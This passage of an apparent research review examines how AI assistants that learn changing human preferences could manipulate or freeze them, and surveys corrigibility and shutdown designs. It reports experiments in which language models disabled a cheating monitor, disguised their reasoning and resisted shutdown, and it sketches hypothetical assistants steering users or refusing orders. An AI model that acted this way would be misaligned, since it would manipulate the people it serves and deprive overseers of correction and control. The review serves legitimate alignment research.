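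For the dinners, the average reward function is

−(a − m)² − Var(θ).

Stopping the drift shrinks the variance, which raises the function by the same amount for every dinner, so this case is riggable. The increase doesn't change what the assistant cooks, but it gives a higher score to a world where the owner's preferences stay fixed. Without the θ² term, which the owner's choices never reveal, the case would be unriggable.

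These results also assume that her taste follows a random walk. If it tends to return to a usual level, halting it while it is away from that level changes its average, so both cases are riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, in a suitably enlarged set of environments, under which the agent behaves in exactly the same way. So in a finite version of the football example, an assistant that speeds up its owner's drift behaves just like one investigating a strong preference that she had all along, and its incentive to amplify her preferences has the same mathematical form as an incentive to learn about them.

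They warn anyone who wants correctable AI that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to settle a great deal beforehand. The counterfactual remedy they suggest ties the reward to what people would have said under some default policy.

### Whether the preference comes first

Four years earlier, Armstrong (2016) had argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that an assistance agent able to predict and manipulate people would force them to confirm whichever goal was easiest to achieve. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disputed this in the comments.

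Armstrong's example was a robot that can deliver something to a person's home or to the office, which takes more energy. If "the right place" means whatever the person says when asked, the robot gains by making the person say "home".

Christiano answered that nobody would naturally build the model that way. A designer would treat the person's words as an effect of an underlying preference, and the robot would use Bayes' rule to infer the preference from the words. If the robot had forced the answer, it would not count the answer as evidence of the preference. If its model left out its ability to affect what people say, it would not try to do so. Christiano wrote, "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior."

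A commenter called jessicata gave a numerical example. An AI thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, which would make a dose worth 5, and a 60% chance that a dose would be worth −5. It also believes that people report their preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had a dose. A dose is then worth −1 on average and yields no extra information, so the AI doesn't give one. The AI is wrong about heroin, since a real person might well ask for more after a dose, but this error gives it no incentive to manipulate anyone.

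Armstrong replied that the AI might learn what heroin does and still assume that people are perfectly rational. It would then conclude that the person has always had a conditional preference to go without heroin unless someone has forced a dose on her, and to have it after that. This preference amounts to real-time reward written as a single unchanging θ. It is fixed before the AI acts, as Christiano required, yet an AI serving it could gain by forcing the first dose.

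Christiano allowed two exceptions. Manipulation could arise if designers wrote the updating rule directly, without a model of where the evidence comes from, or if they used a model in which the person's preferences depend on what the AI does. Christiano doubted that anyone would do either. But adding influenceable drift to an assistance game does the second, and designers have a reason to add it, because people's preferences do respond to what they eat, watch and hear.

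An assistant has no reason to manipulate its owner's preferences if its actions don't affect them, even if they change every week and remain unknown to it. Christiano's reasoning also covers an assistant that wrongly believes its actions have no effect. It would stay uncertain, keep its reason to defer, and have no plan to steer its owner, although its cooking might still shape her tastes by accident. This protection is weaker for systems that learn by trial and error, like the simulated recommenders, because they can learn that influencing people increases their reward without an explicit model of how people change.

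Some people doubt that there is a settled preference for the assistant to find. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable agents*, a post about this kind of learning, one commenter argues that a person's considered values exist only at the end of a long process of reflection, so they can't cause her behaviour now. Another asks why anyone should care about the outcome of that process unless she already values it, in which case her values effectively exist already. If the first commenter is right, an assistant that takes part in the reflection helps create the standard it will later be judged by.

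Rohin Shah, who has argued that the best policy in an assistance game won't rig its own learning, accepts that this argument doesn't cover people who acquire new preferences, calling that "a challenge that assistance games don't even come close to addressing". In the example under discussion, a woman feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would love them after a few tries. It seems fine for an AI to talk her into trying some, but terrible for it to talk her into trying heroin, and also wrong for it to prevent her tastes from ever changing. A model that records only that θ changed can't distinguish these three cases.

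### What might hold the assistant back

People may object to having their preferences held steady, and an assistant that serves their preferences should count that objection. In the dinner example, the saving of 2.3 is equivalent to about 0.11 a week. If the owner's objection outweighs that, the assistant does better to let her preferences drift.

If the assistant doesn't know whether she would mind, it has a reason to ask. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that she would, and that her minding would lower the total value to her by 10. Going ahead without asking is worth 2.27 − 1, or 1.27. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 2.27, or 2.04, and is still better if she answers wrongly a quarter of the time. This is the off-switch argument applied to whether to hold her preferences still, and it works well if that question comes up as a single proposal.

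An assistant stabilizes its owner's preferences through hundreds of small decisions, such as which recipe to suggest or which article to leave out, and it usually won't ask her about them. If the benefit of asking is spread over a hundred decisions, it is less than 0.01 for each, which hardly justifies an interruption. The owner can't easily object on her own initiative either, because she never sees the options the assistant left out.

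Users who do notice may have to work to be understood. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes users whose clicks don't always reflect their real interests. They can align a recommender with those interests only if they are sufficiently foresighted. Being able to send a signal that takes some effort and has no direct reward helps them show what they want without leaving the platform. Similarly, an owner could ask for something unfamiliar every Friday just to show that she is still open to change.

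Stabilizing her tastes may also leave her worse off. The dinner model assumes that a fixed taste is as good for her as a changing one, but her circumstances change too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that systems that tie people strongly to their past preferences become increasingly misaligned as the environment changes. If her tastes stayed the same after a diabetes diagnosis, for example, the assistant could easily predict what she wanted but would find it hard to feed her well. An assistant that took this into account would gain less from keeping her tastes fixed.

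Outsiders might detect the effect by comparing owners whose assistants have stopped the drift with owners whose assistants don't interfere. One household wouldn't be enough, since some people's tastes would have stayed the same anyway. With the numbers above, the difference between two readings taken a year apart has a variance of 2 from noise alone, and drift adds another 2.08. With a hundred owners in each group, the gap in variance between the groups would be more than three times its standard error. The sample would have to be much larger if the assistants only slowed the drift.

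They would also have to rule out simple mistakes, because current assistants sometimes hold people to old preferences without gaining anything by it. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models detect that a life event has changed what a user wants. One user likes Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and prefers direct frameworks, but never states the new preference. All 25 leading models tested sometimes answered according to a preference the user no longer had.

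Other assistants resist explicit requests. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes assistants with long memories that treat what they know about a user as a reason to contest or redirect a new instruction. When the assistant quietly substituted something else, people still completed their task, but what they sent matched their instruction less well. Fewer people completed the task when the assistant resisted openly, but what they sent was faithful to their instruction, and open resistance at least lets the user know there is something to overrule.

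### When she asks for it

Some people want help to keep their current preferences, as Alice does with healthy eating in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Smokers who are quitting, students preparing for an exam and people with a savings plan might ask for similar help. An assistant would be useless to them if it never stabilized their preferences, and not much better if it dropped a resolution as soon as they were tempted.

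*Constructive Alignment* supports commitment mechanisms of this kind as a way to bring people's everyday choices into line with their longer-term commitments. It also proposes that an AI's influence on someone is acceptable if she endorses what happened when she looks back with the preferences she ends up with. That test works for Alice if she finishes the year healthier and pleased about it. But an assistant that has held her preferences still without being asked can pass too easily, because someone whose preferences have hardly moved will tend to approve of what she approved of at the start.

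It is hard to decide when a resolution ends. When Alice later asks for fast food, she may be giving in to a craving or she may have changed her mind. Waiting can help the assistant tell which. If a craving halves every day, only an eighth of it remains after three days, while a change of mind that keeps 99% of its strength each day is almost intact. The assistant could therefore refuse tonight and comply if she repeats the request three days later. It would still be deferring to her, but after a delay that she could agree to when she made the resolution.

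Without such terms, the assistant has to judge whether she still wants to be held to it. In a task like the dinners it is a poor judge, because it gains whenever the answer is yes. It might treat a passing remark about eating better as a lasting instruction, or encourage her to make resolutions. A request she made unprompted, with an end date and a way out that the assistant can't block, is much better evidence that she wants the stability.

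## Designs meant to keep deference without the incentive to influence

Several proposed designs might prevent an assistant from benefiting by keeping its owner's preferences from changing. A successful design has to keep the assistant willing to be stopped even after it has learned nearly everything about what she wants, and it must not reward the assistant for changing how her preferences drift. Most of the designs come from papers that don't consider drift, so one has to infer how drift would affect them.

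### Serving what she would have said

Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. It can't affect what that person wrote. If the reward is instead whatever will be written in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write its own. Armstrong and colleagues propose a third version, in which the reward is whatever someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

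In general, the designer picks a default policy π, such as staying off, or asking one question and then stopping. In each environment μ that the agent might be in, the probability of a reward function R becomes

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h),

where h runs over the complete histories that the default policy could produce, and P(R | h) is the original learning rule. Nothing that the agent really does appears on the right-hand side, so this makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

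They tested the method in the grid world with the money and the stethoscope. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the correct career was whichever one she would name. The table gives the reward each agent's best policy earns by that standard.

| What the parents will say | Original rule | Counterfactual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
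| Each answer a separate coin toss | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the original agent can predict the mother's answer, but the answer doesn't count until the agent walks over and hears it. In the third, the original agent asks the father because he is closer, and pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree. The comparison necessarily favours the counterfactual agent, because that agent's rule defines which career is correct.

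Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss preferences that change, but their method resembles natural-shifts reward, which uses the preferences a person would have had without the AI. An assistant built this way gains nothing by making its real owner easier to please, but it could still gain by changing what she does. For example, if she would have wanted curry had there been no assistant, but would now veto it, the assistant does better if it can persuade her to accept it.

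She also becomes less able to correct the assistant, because it stays uncertain but she can resolve little of that uncertainty. Suppose her real taste and the taste she would have had without the assistant start out the same and then drift at the same rate. If half of the variance comes from events that would have happened anyway, the changes in the two tastes have a correlation of 0.5. Knowing her real taste exactly would then remove only a quarter of the assistant's uncertainty about the taste she would have had without it. When she says yes or no to something that was worth nothing to her at the start, her honest answer is wrong by the assistant's standard a third of the time.

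Moreover, if the default is to leave the agent off, the reward reflects what people would want if they had never used it. It therefore omits everything they learn by watching the agent work, including any reason to shut it down. A default in which the agent regularly asks questions would recover some of this information, but only what people would tell an agent that does nothing else.

### Preferences about the assistant's own conduct

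In an article on Arbital, Paul Christiano proposes that the agent learn how people want it to behave as well as what they want it to achieve. In his example, a robot has to deliver an item and assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting it at home and 40% to the user wanting it at the office. The right delivery is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and if the user saw the robot going the wrong way, they would say so.

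A simple robot adopts the reward function that best explains what it has seen so far, which is the one that favours home. Under that function, a delivery to the home is worth 1. Passing the restaurant is worth only 0.6, because there is a 40% chance that the user will redirect the robot to the office. The robot would therefore give up as much as 0.4 to avoid being seen.

One remedy is to give the robot a fixed goal of maximising expected utility given everything it will ever observe, including future feedback. Avoiding the user then has an expected utility of 0.6, compared with 1 for passing the restaurant, so the robot would give up as much as 0.4 to be seen. This is the Bayesian learning that Christiano defended against Armstrong. The robot has a reason to seek correction only while it has something to learn, so this remedy does not solve the problem of fully updated deference.

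Christiano's other remedy doesn't have this limit, because it gives the robot an instruction that still applies when the robot is certain about the address. The user would obviously say no if asked whether the robot should dodge feedback, and the robot can learn this the same way it learns about deliveries. Christiano calls what it learns "robust instructions", since people have no fundamental interest in how a robot reasons. He considers this remedy more ad hoc than the fixed definition, but easier to use in a robot with limited memory that can only approximate Bayesian reasoning.

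The article doesn't cover changing preferences, but the idea extends to them naturally. An owner would probably say no if asked whether the assistant should limit her to twelve recipes to keep her tastes predictable. An assistant that could predict this answer would have a reason not to limit her, and wouldn't need to interrupt her about each recipe.

However, this protection depends on how accurately the assistant predicts her approval. It might become sure that she would approve of its ignoring some kinds of order, such as an order to cancel the groceries that she gives after a large lunch, and nothing in the design would then make it obey. Her views about its conduct can also drift. If she gets tired of questions and says so, the assistant should ask fewer. But if it serves her later approval as well as her present approval, it has an incentive to make her tired of them.

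### Giving weight to the order itself

*The Veto Variable* conjectures that most agents in practice will have settled goals rather than be uncertain about their goals. An agent with settled goals needs a reason other than uncertainty to defer.

In reply to Thornley's 2024 theorem on shutdown, Thorstad suggests an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes. The theorem assumes that an agent cares only about what happens after it has or hasn't tampered with its shutdown button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad points out that this is implausible once someone has asked the agent to stop. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will prefer a history in which it was asked to stop and did so to one in which it refused, even if it would otherwise rather keep going.

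Thornley answers that it would be difficult to train agents to be averse to tampering with their buttons. Thorstad replies that designers would need to train this specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. The fact that an agent won't always do what people want doesn't show that it cares so little about their wishes.

This reason to obey doesn't fade as the assistant learns its owner's tastes, but other considerations can outweigh it. For example, the patient assistant expected about 958 points from carrying on through its owner's temporary dislike, so it would accept permanent shutdown only if defying her counted as a larger loss.

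Benavoli and colleagues would prevent any such trade. They first consider a robot that values its task and its shutdown separately and adds the two values. If it always prefers to stay on, it will resist shutdown, and if it always prefers to be off, it won't be useful. Its preference therefore has to depend on what the person says, so that it prefers being off when she says "shut down" and being on when she tells it to continue.

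A finite bonus for obeying her might still be smaller than the value of some task. They therefore drop the Archimedean property, roughly the assumption that enough small gains always add up to more than any large one. Their robot compares two plans first by whether they respect the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only if the plans tie. They show that this ranking meets the usual requirements for shutdown, but say it would be hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

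Current language models don't reliably follow such a ranking. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put an instruction to allow shutdown either in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence, or in the user's message. Most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction was in the system prompt.

Giving obedience strict priority has awkward consequences when outcomes are uncertain. If checking the off switch once more makes obedience even slightly more likely, the agent will always choose to do that over making dinner.

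Neither proposal addresses changing preferences, and both seem to leave the assistant a reason to influence them. An assistant that is averse to defying orders does better if it never receives an order it would rather not follow. Under a strict ranking, a week in which she gives no shutdown order ties at the first level with a week in which she gives one and the assistant obeys. Task performance breaks the tie, and the assistant gets more done if she never gives the order. Unless the first level also penalises influencing her decision, the assistant gains by keeping her content enough not to give it.

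### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the agent's single reward with five, which are, in order of priority:

- deference, worth 1 if the agent proposes an action and waits, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off;
- switch access, a penalty for any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works;
- truthfulness, worth 1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise;
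- caution, a penalty for changing how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals;
- the task itself, worth between −B and B.

The agent adds these up using weights α₁ to α₅, which are far enough apart that waiting is worth more than anything the agent could gain from the task by acting alone. For example, α₁ has to be greater than α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅. Theorem 1 states that in a single round the best policy always waits for approval, whatever each side knows and however often the person errs. The proof doesn't rely on the agent being uncertain about the person's preferences, so learning them doesn't weaken the result.

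The drawback is that the assistant asks constantly. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, constant asking got less reward than the best policy unless the assistant could tell the person which code it had written.

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to many rounds and to any copies the agent makes of itself, even if it has learned the five objectives imperfectly. But the theorem's conditions are very restrictive. Each of three safety margins must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The smallest margin is less than α₄, while M is more than four times α₄, so γ must be less than 1/9.

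An agent with such a low discount factor would hardly plan beyond the next round. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights for more patient agents, but this can't satisfy the condition, because larger weights also increase M. The theorem's upper limit on the chance of failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra round. A patient agent with these objectives might still behave well, but the theorem doesn't prove that it would.

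Nayebi doesn't consider changing preferences. The second objective keeps the off switch working, but doesn't stop the assistant from making the owner less inclined to use it. The truthfulness objective rules out lies, but an assistant can still influence people by choosing which true things to mention. For example, the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained talked users out of travelling partly by asking about the weather.

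The caution objective could even reward the assistant for keeping the owner's preferences from changing. Its penalty compares the world after an action with the world as it is now. Suppose the only other goal in the penalty is to please the owner with mild food. In the first example of drift, the assistant was 95% sure that she liked mild food, and the chance that she would like it a week later was 86%. The penalty is then 0.09, although the assistant did nothing to cause the change. If serving mild dinners every night halved the chance that her preference flips, it would also halve the penalty, to 0.045. Since caution ranks above the task, the assistant might serve them even on nights when she would enjoy something else more. The designer could avoid this by comparing the result with what would have happened without the assistant.

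### Scoring the assistant as if it had refused

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* removes the agent's reason to prevent an order from being given. The agent first gets the ability to refuse any update to its goal, including shutdown, at no cost to itself. Its reward for each action then becomes the value that the action would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused all updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them:

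R_C(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ × 1(i = accept).

Here Q is the total future reward that the agent predicts under its original goal, and i is its decision to accept or refuse updates.

Suppose an assistant has to fetch a parcel worth 10 to it. The direct route passes its owner, who will tell it to stop half the time. A side route avoids her but loses 1 point. With a bonus of 0.1, the choices have these values:

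| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse any order to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept it | 5 | 10.1 |
| Side route, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Side route, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

With the original goal, the assistant takes the direct route and ignores her, though it would take the side route if it had to obey. With the transformed goal, it takes the direct route and stops if she tells it to.

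Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself, provided an action's results don't depend on which goal the agent holds. Until someone requests an update, the agent achieves its original goal as well as it would have without the transformation. It doesn't have to be uncertain about anything, so it stays willing to stop as it learns more.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and knew that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Given the chance, models with the ordinary goal disabled the monitor 73% of the time, compared with 1% for models with the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. Models with the transformed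 goal still cheated in about 92% of cases, as the theory predicts, because the transformation leaves the original goal in place. Describing a goal in a prompt is a weaker test than training a model to have it.

The paper gives three reasons for wanting an agent to accept updates: its goal may be specified wrongly, it may learn the goal wrongly, or the goal may change. It doesn't analyse an agent that causes the change. The score is calculated as if the agent would refuse every order, so the agent gains nothing by preventing one, whether by taking a side route or by keeping its owner content.

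But the agent still does whatever else serves its original goal. If that goal is real-time reward, an agent planning ten steps ahead will show Bob conspiracy theories. It would stop if he objected before the first step took effect, but after that he has no reason to object. Hudson acknowledges that an AI may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect, and that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage an AI from preventing updates when it gives up nothing by doing so.

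### Not caring how long it runs

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents that have no preference about when they are shut down. These agents have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so it would choose between them at random.

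These preferences are incomplete but coherent. For example, someone might always choose mint ice cream with chocolate chips over plain mint, but choose at random between pistachio and either kind of mint.

In practice, an agent can never be sure how long it will run, so it chooses between actions that each leave some chance of every possible length. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to make one outcome more likely than another if it has no preference between them. It follows that a POST agent never gives anything up to change how long it runs.

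In Thornley's example, an agent cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it doesn't make the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of surviving to make the other two. Resisting produces more paperclips on average, 1.8 compared with 1.2. But allowing shutdown produces one more paperclip than resisting whether the agent's life is short (one compared with none) or long (three compared with two), so the POST agent allows it.

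Thornley proves that such an agent never resists shutdown when resisting would use up resources it could have spent on its goals. The result doesn't depend on what those goals are or how sure the agent is of them. Researchers have trained simple agents to behave this way by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length.

Thorstad objects that longer lives are often better because the agent can do more good in them. He compares the POST agent to a tax dodger who decides not to pay because he will be richer that way whether or not he goes to prison. The dodger forgets that paying makes prison less likely. Similarly, a POST agent would choose at random between a short life and a long one, however many more coins it could collect in the long one.

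Thornley replies to a similar comparison that the tax dodger's reasoning fails because he prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to prison. The POST agent has no such preference for a longer life, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. Its owner might still find it inconvenient. If a flat battery counted as shutdown, a household robot of this kind wouldn't go to the trouble of recharging itself.

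Hudson has a different criticism, that the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Suppose an assistant can earn its owner $1 today, or $3 tomorrow if it is still running. If it gives equal weight to running for one day and running for two, it chooses the $3, even if it is 99.99% likely to be off by then. Designers can choose other weights, but those weights won't depend on the actual chance of shutdown.

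Thornley doesn't discuss changing human preferences. Deference that doesn't depend on what the agent knows should survive both learning and drift, but an agent with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) that optimizes real-time reward would still have an incentive to influence people. For example, if Bob's AI gives equal weight to trajectories of one to ten steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores 3,500 in total, while leaving him alone scores 550.

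The shutdown guarantee also doesn't cover an agent that makes its shutdown less likely without giving anything up to do so. Thornley's example is a paperclip agent that builds a factory on top of its off switch because that is the most convenient place. An assistant that makes its owner's tastes more stable in order to cook her better dinners is in the same position, because this makes her less likely to switch it off.

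For the factory case, Thornley proposes several ways of shutting the agent down, since it is unlikely to block them all by chance. This works less well for the household assistant if the same contented owner controls every switch. Someone whose preferences the assistant doesn't shape would have to control at least one. The proposal also covers only shutdown, so it wouldn't make the assistant accept a correction to its model of how the owner's tastes change.

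### Preserving what people can choose

The designs so far leave the assistant's ordinary goal in place, or tie it to some version of the owner's preferences. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham instead have the robot maximise people's power to achieve whatever they might want. For each of many possible goals g, it estimates C_g, the chance that a person would achieve g if she tried, reduced for any delay. Her power is then

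I = log₂ Σ_g C_g².

If the owner can reliably have any of eight dinners, her power is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the robot buys ingredients for only four of them, her power falls to 2 bits. If she can ask for any of the eight but gets what she asks for only half the time, her power falls to 1 bit, because squaring C_g gives reliable options extra weight.

Heitzig and Potham derive the form of this measure from axioms. One axiom is that adding a goal she can't achieve doesn't change her power, and another is that moving capability from a less achievable goal to a more achievable one increases it. The axioms require an exponent greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2. They combine the power of several people with a formula that gives extra weight to those who have the least.

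The robot has a reason to follow ordinary orders. She can achieve eight goals if it cooks whichever of the eight dinners she asks for, but only one if it always cooks what it thinks best. This reason is just as strong after ten years because it doesn't depend on learning what she likes.

The paper explicitly allows people's goals to change. The robot's score doesn't depend on which dinner a person wants, so the robot gains nothing by changing her tastes or keeping them the same. It can still gain by changing how well she pursues her goals, for instance by teaching her to give clearer instructions.

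Permanent shutdown is harder to secure. Heitzig and Potham argue that the robot will tend to be corrigible, but they also expect it to protect itself from harm. These tendencies can conflict because the robot favours whichever next state leaves people with more power. Suppose its owner can choose from sixteen dinners with the robot's help and eight without it. If the robot obeys an order to shut down for good, she can achieve nine goals (the eight dinners and the shutdown itself), or about 3.2 bits. If it refuses but still cooks whatever she asks for, she can achieve sixteen, or 4 bits. A robot that compared only these two results would lean towards refusing. It would accept shutdown more readily if she could achieve nearly as much without its help.

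The objective also needs an accurate model of what people would do in pursuit of each goal, and its usefulness is still uncertain. Heitzig and Potham hypothesize that a robot can be safe and useful without knowing what anyone wants, but they leave empirical tests to a companion paper. In the household example, the robot would have a reason to keep chilli in the cupboard after its owner stopped liking it, in case she wanted it again.
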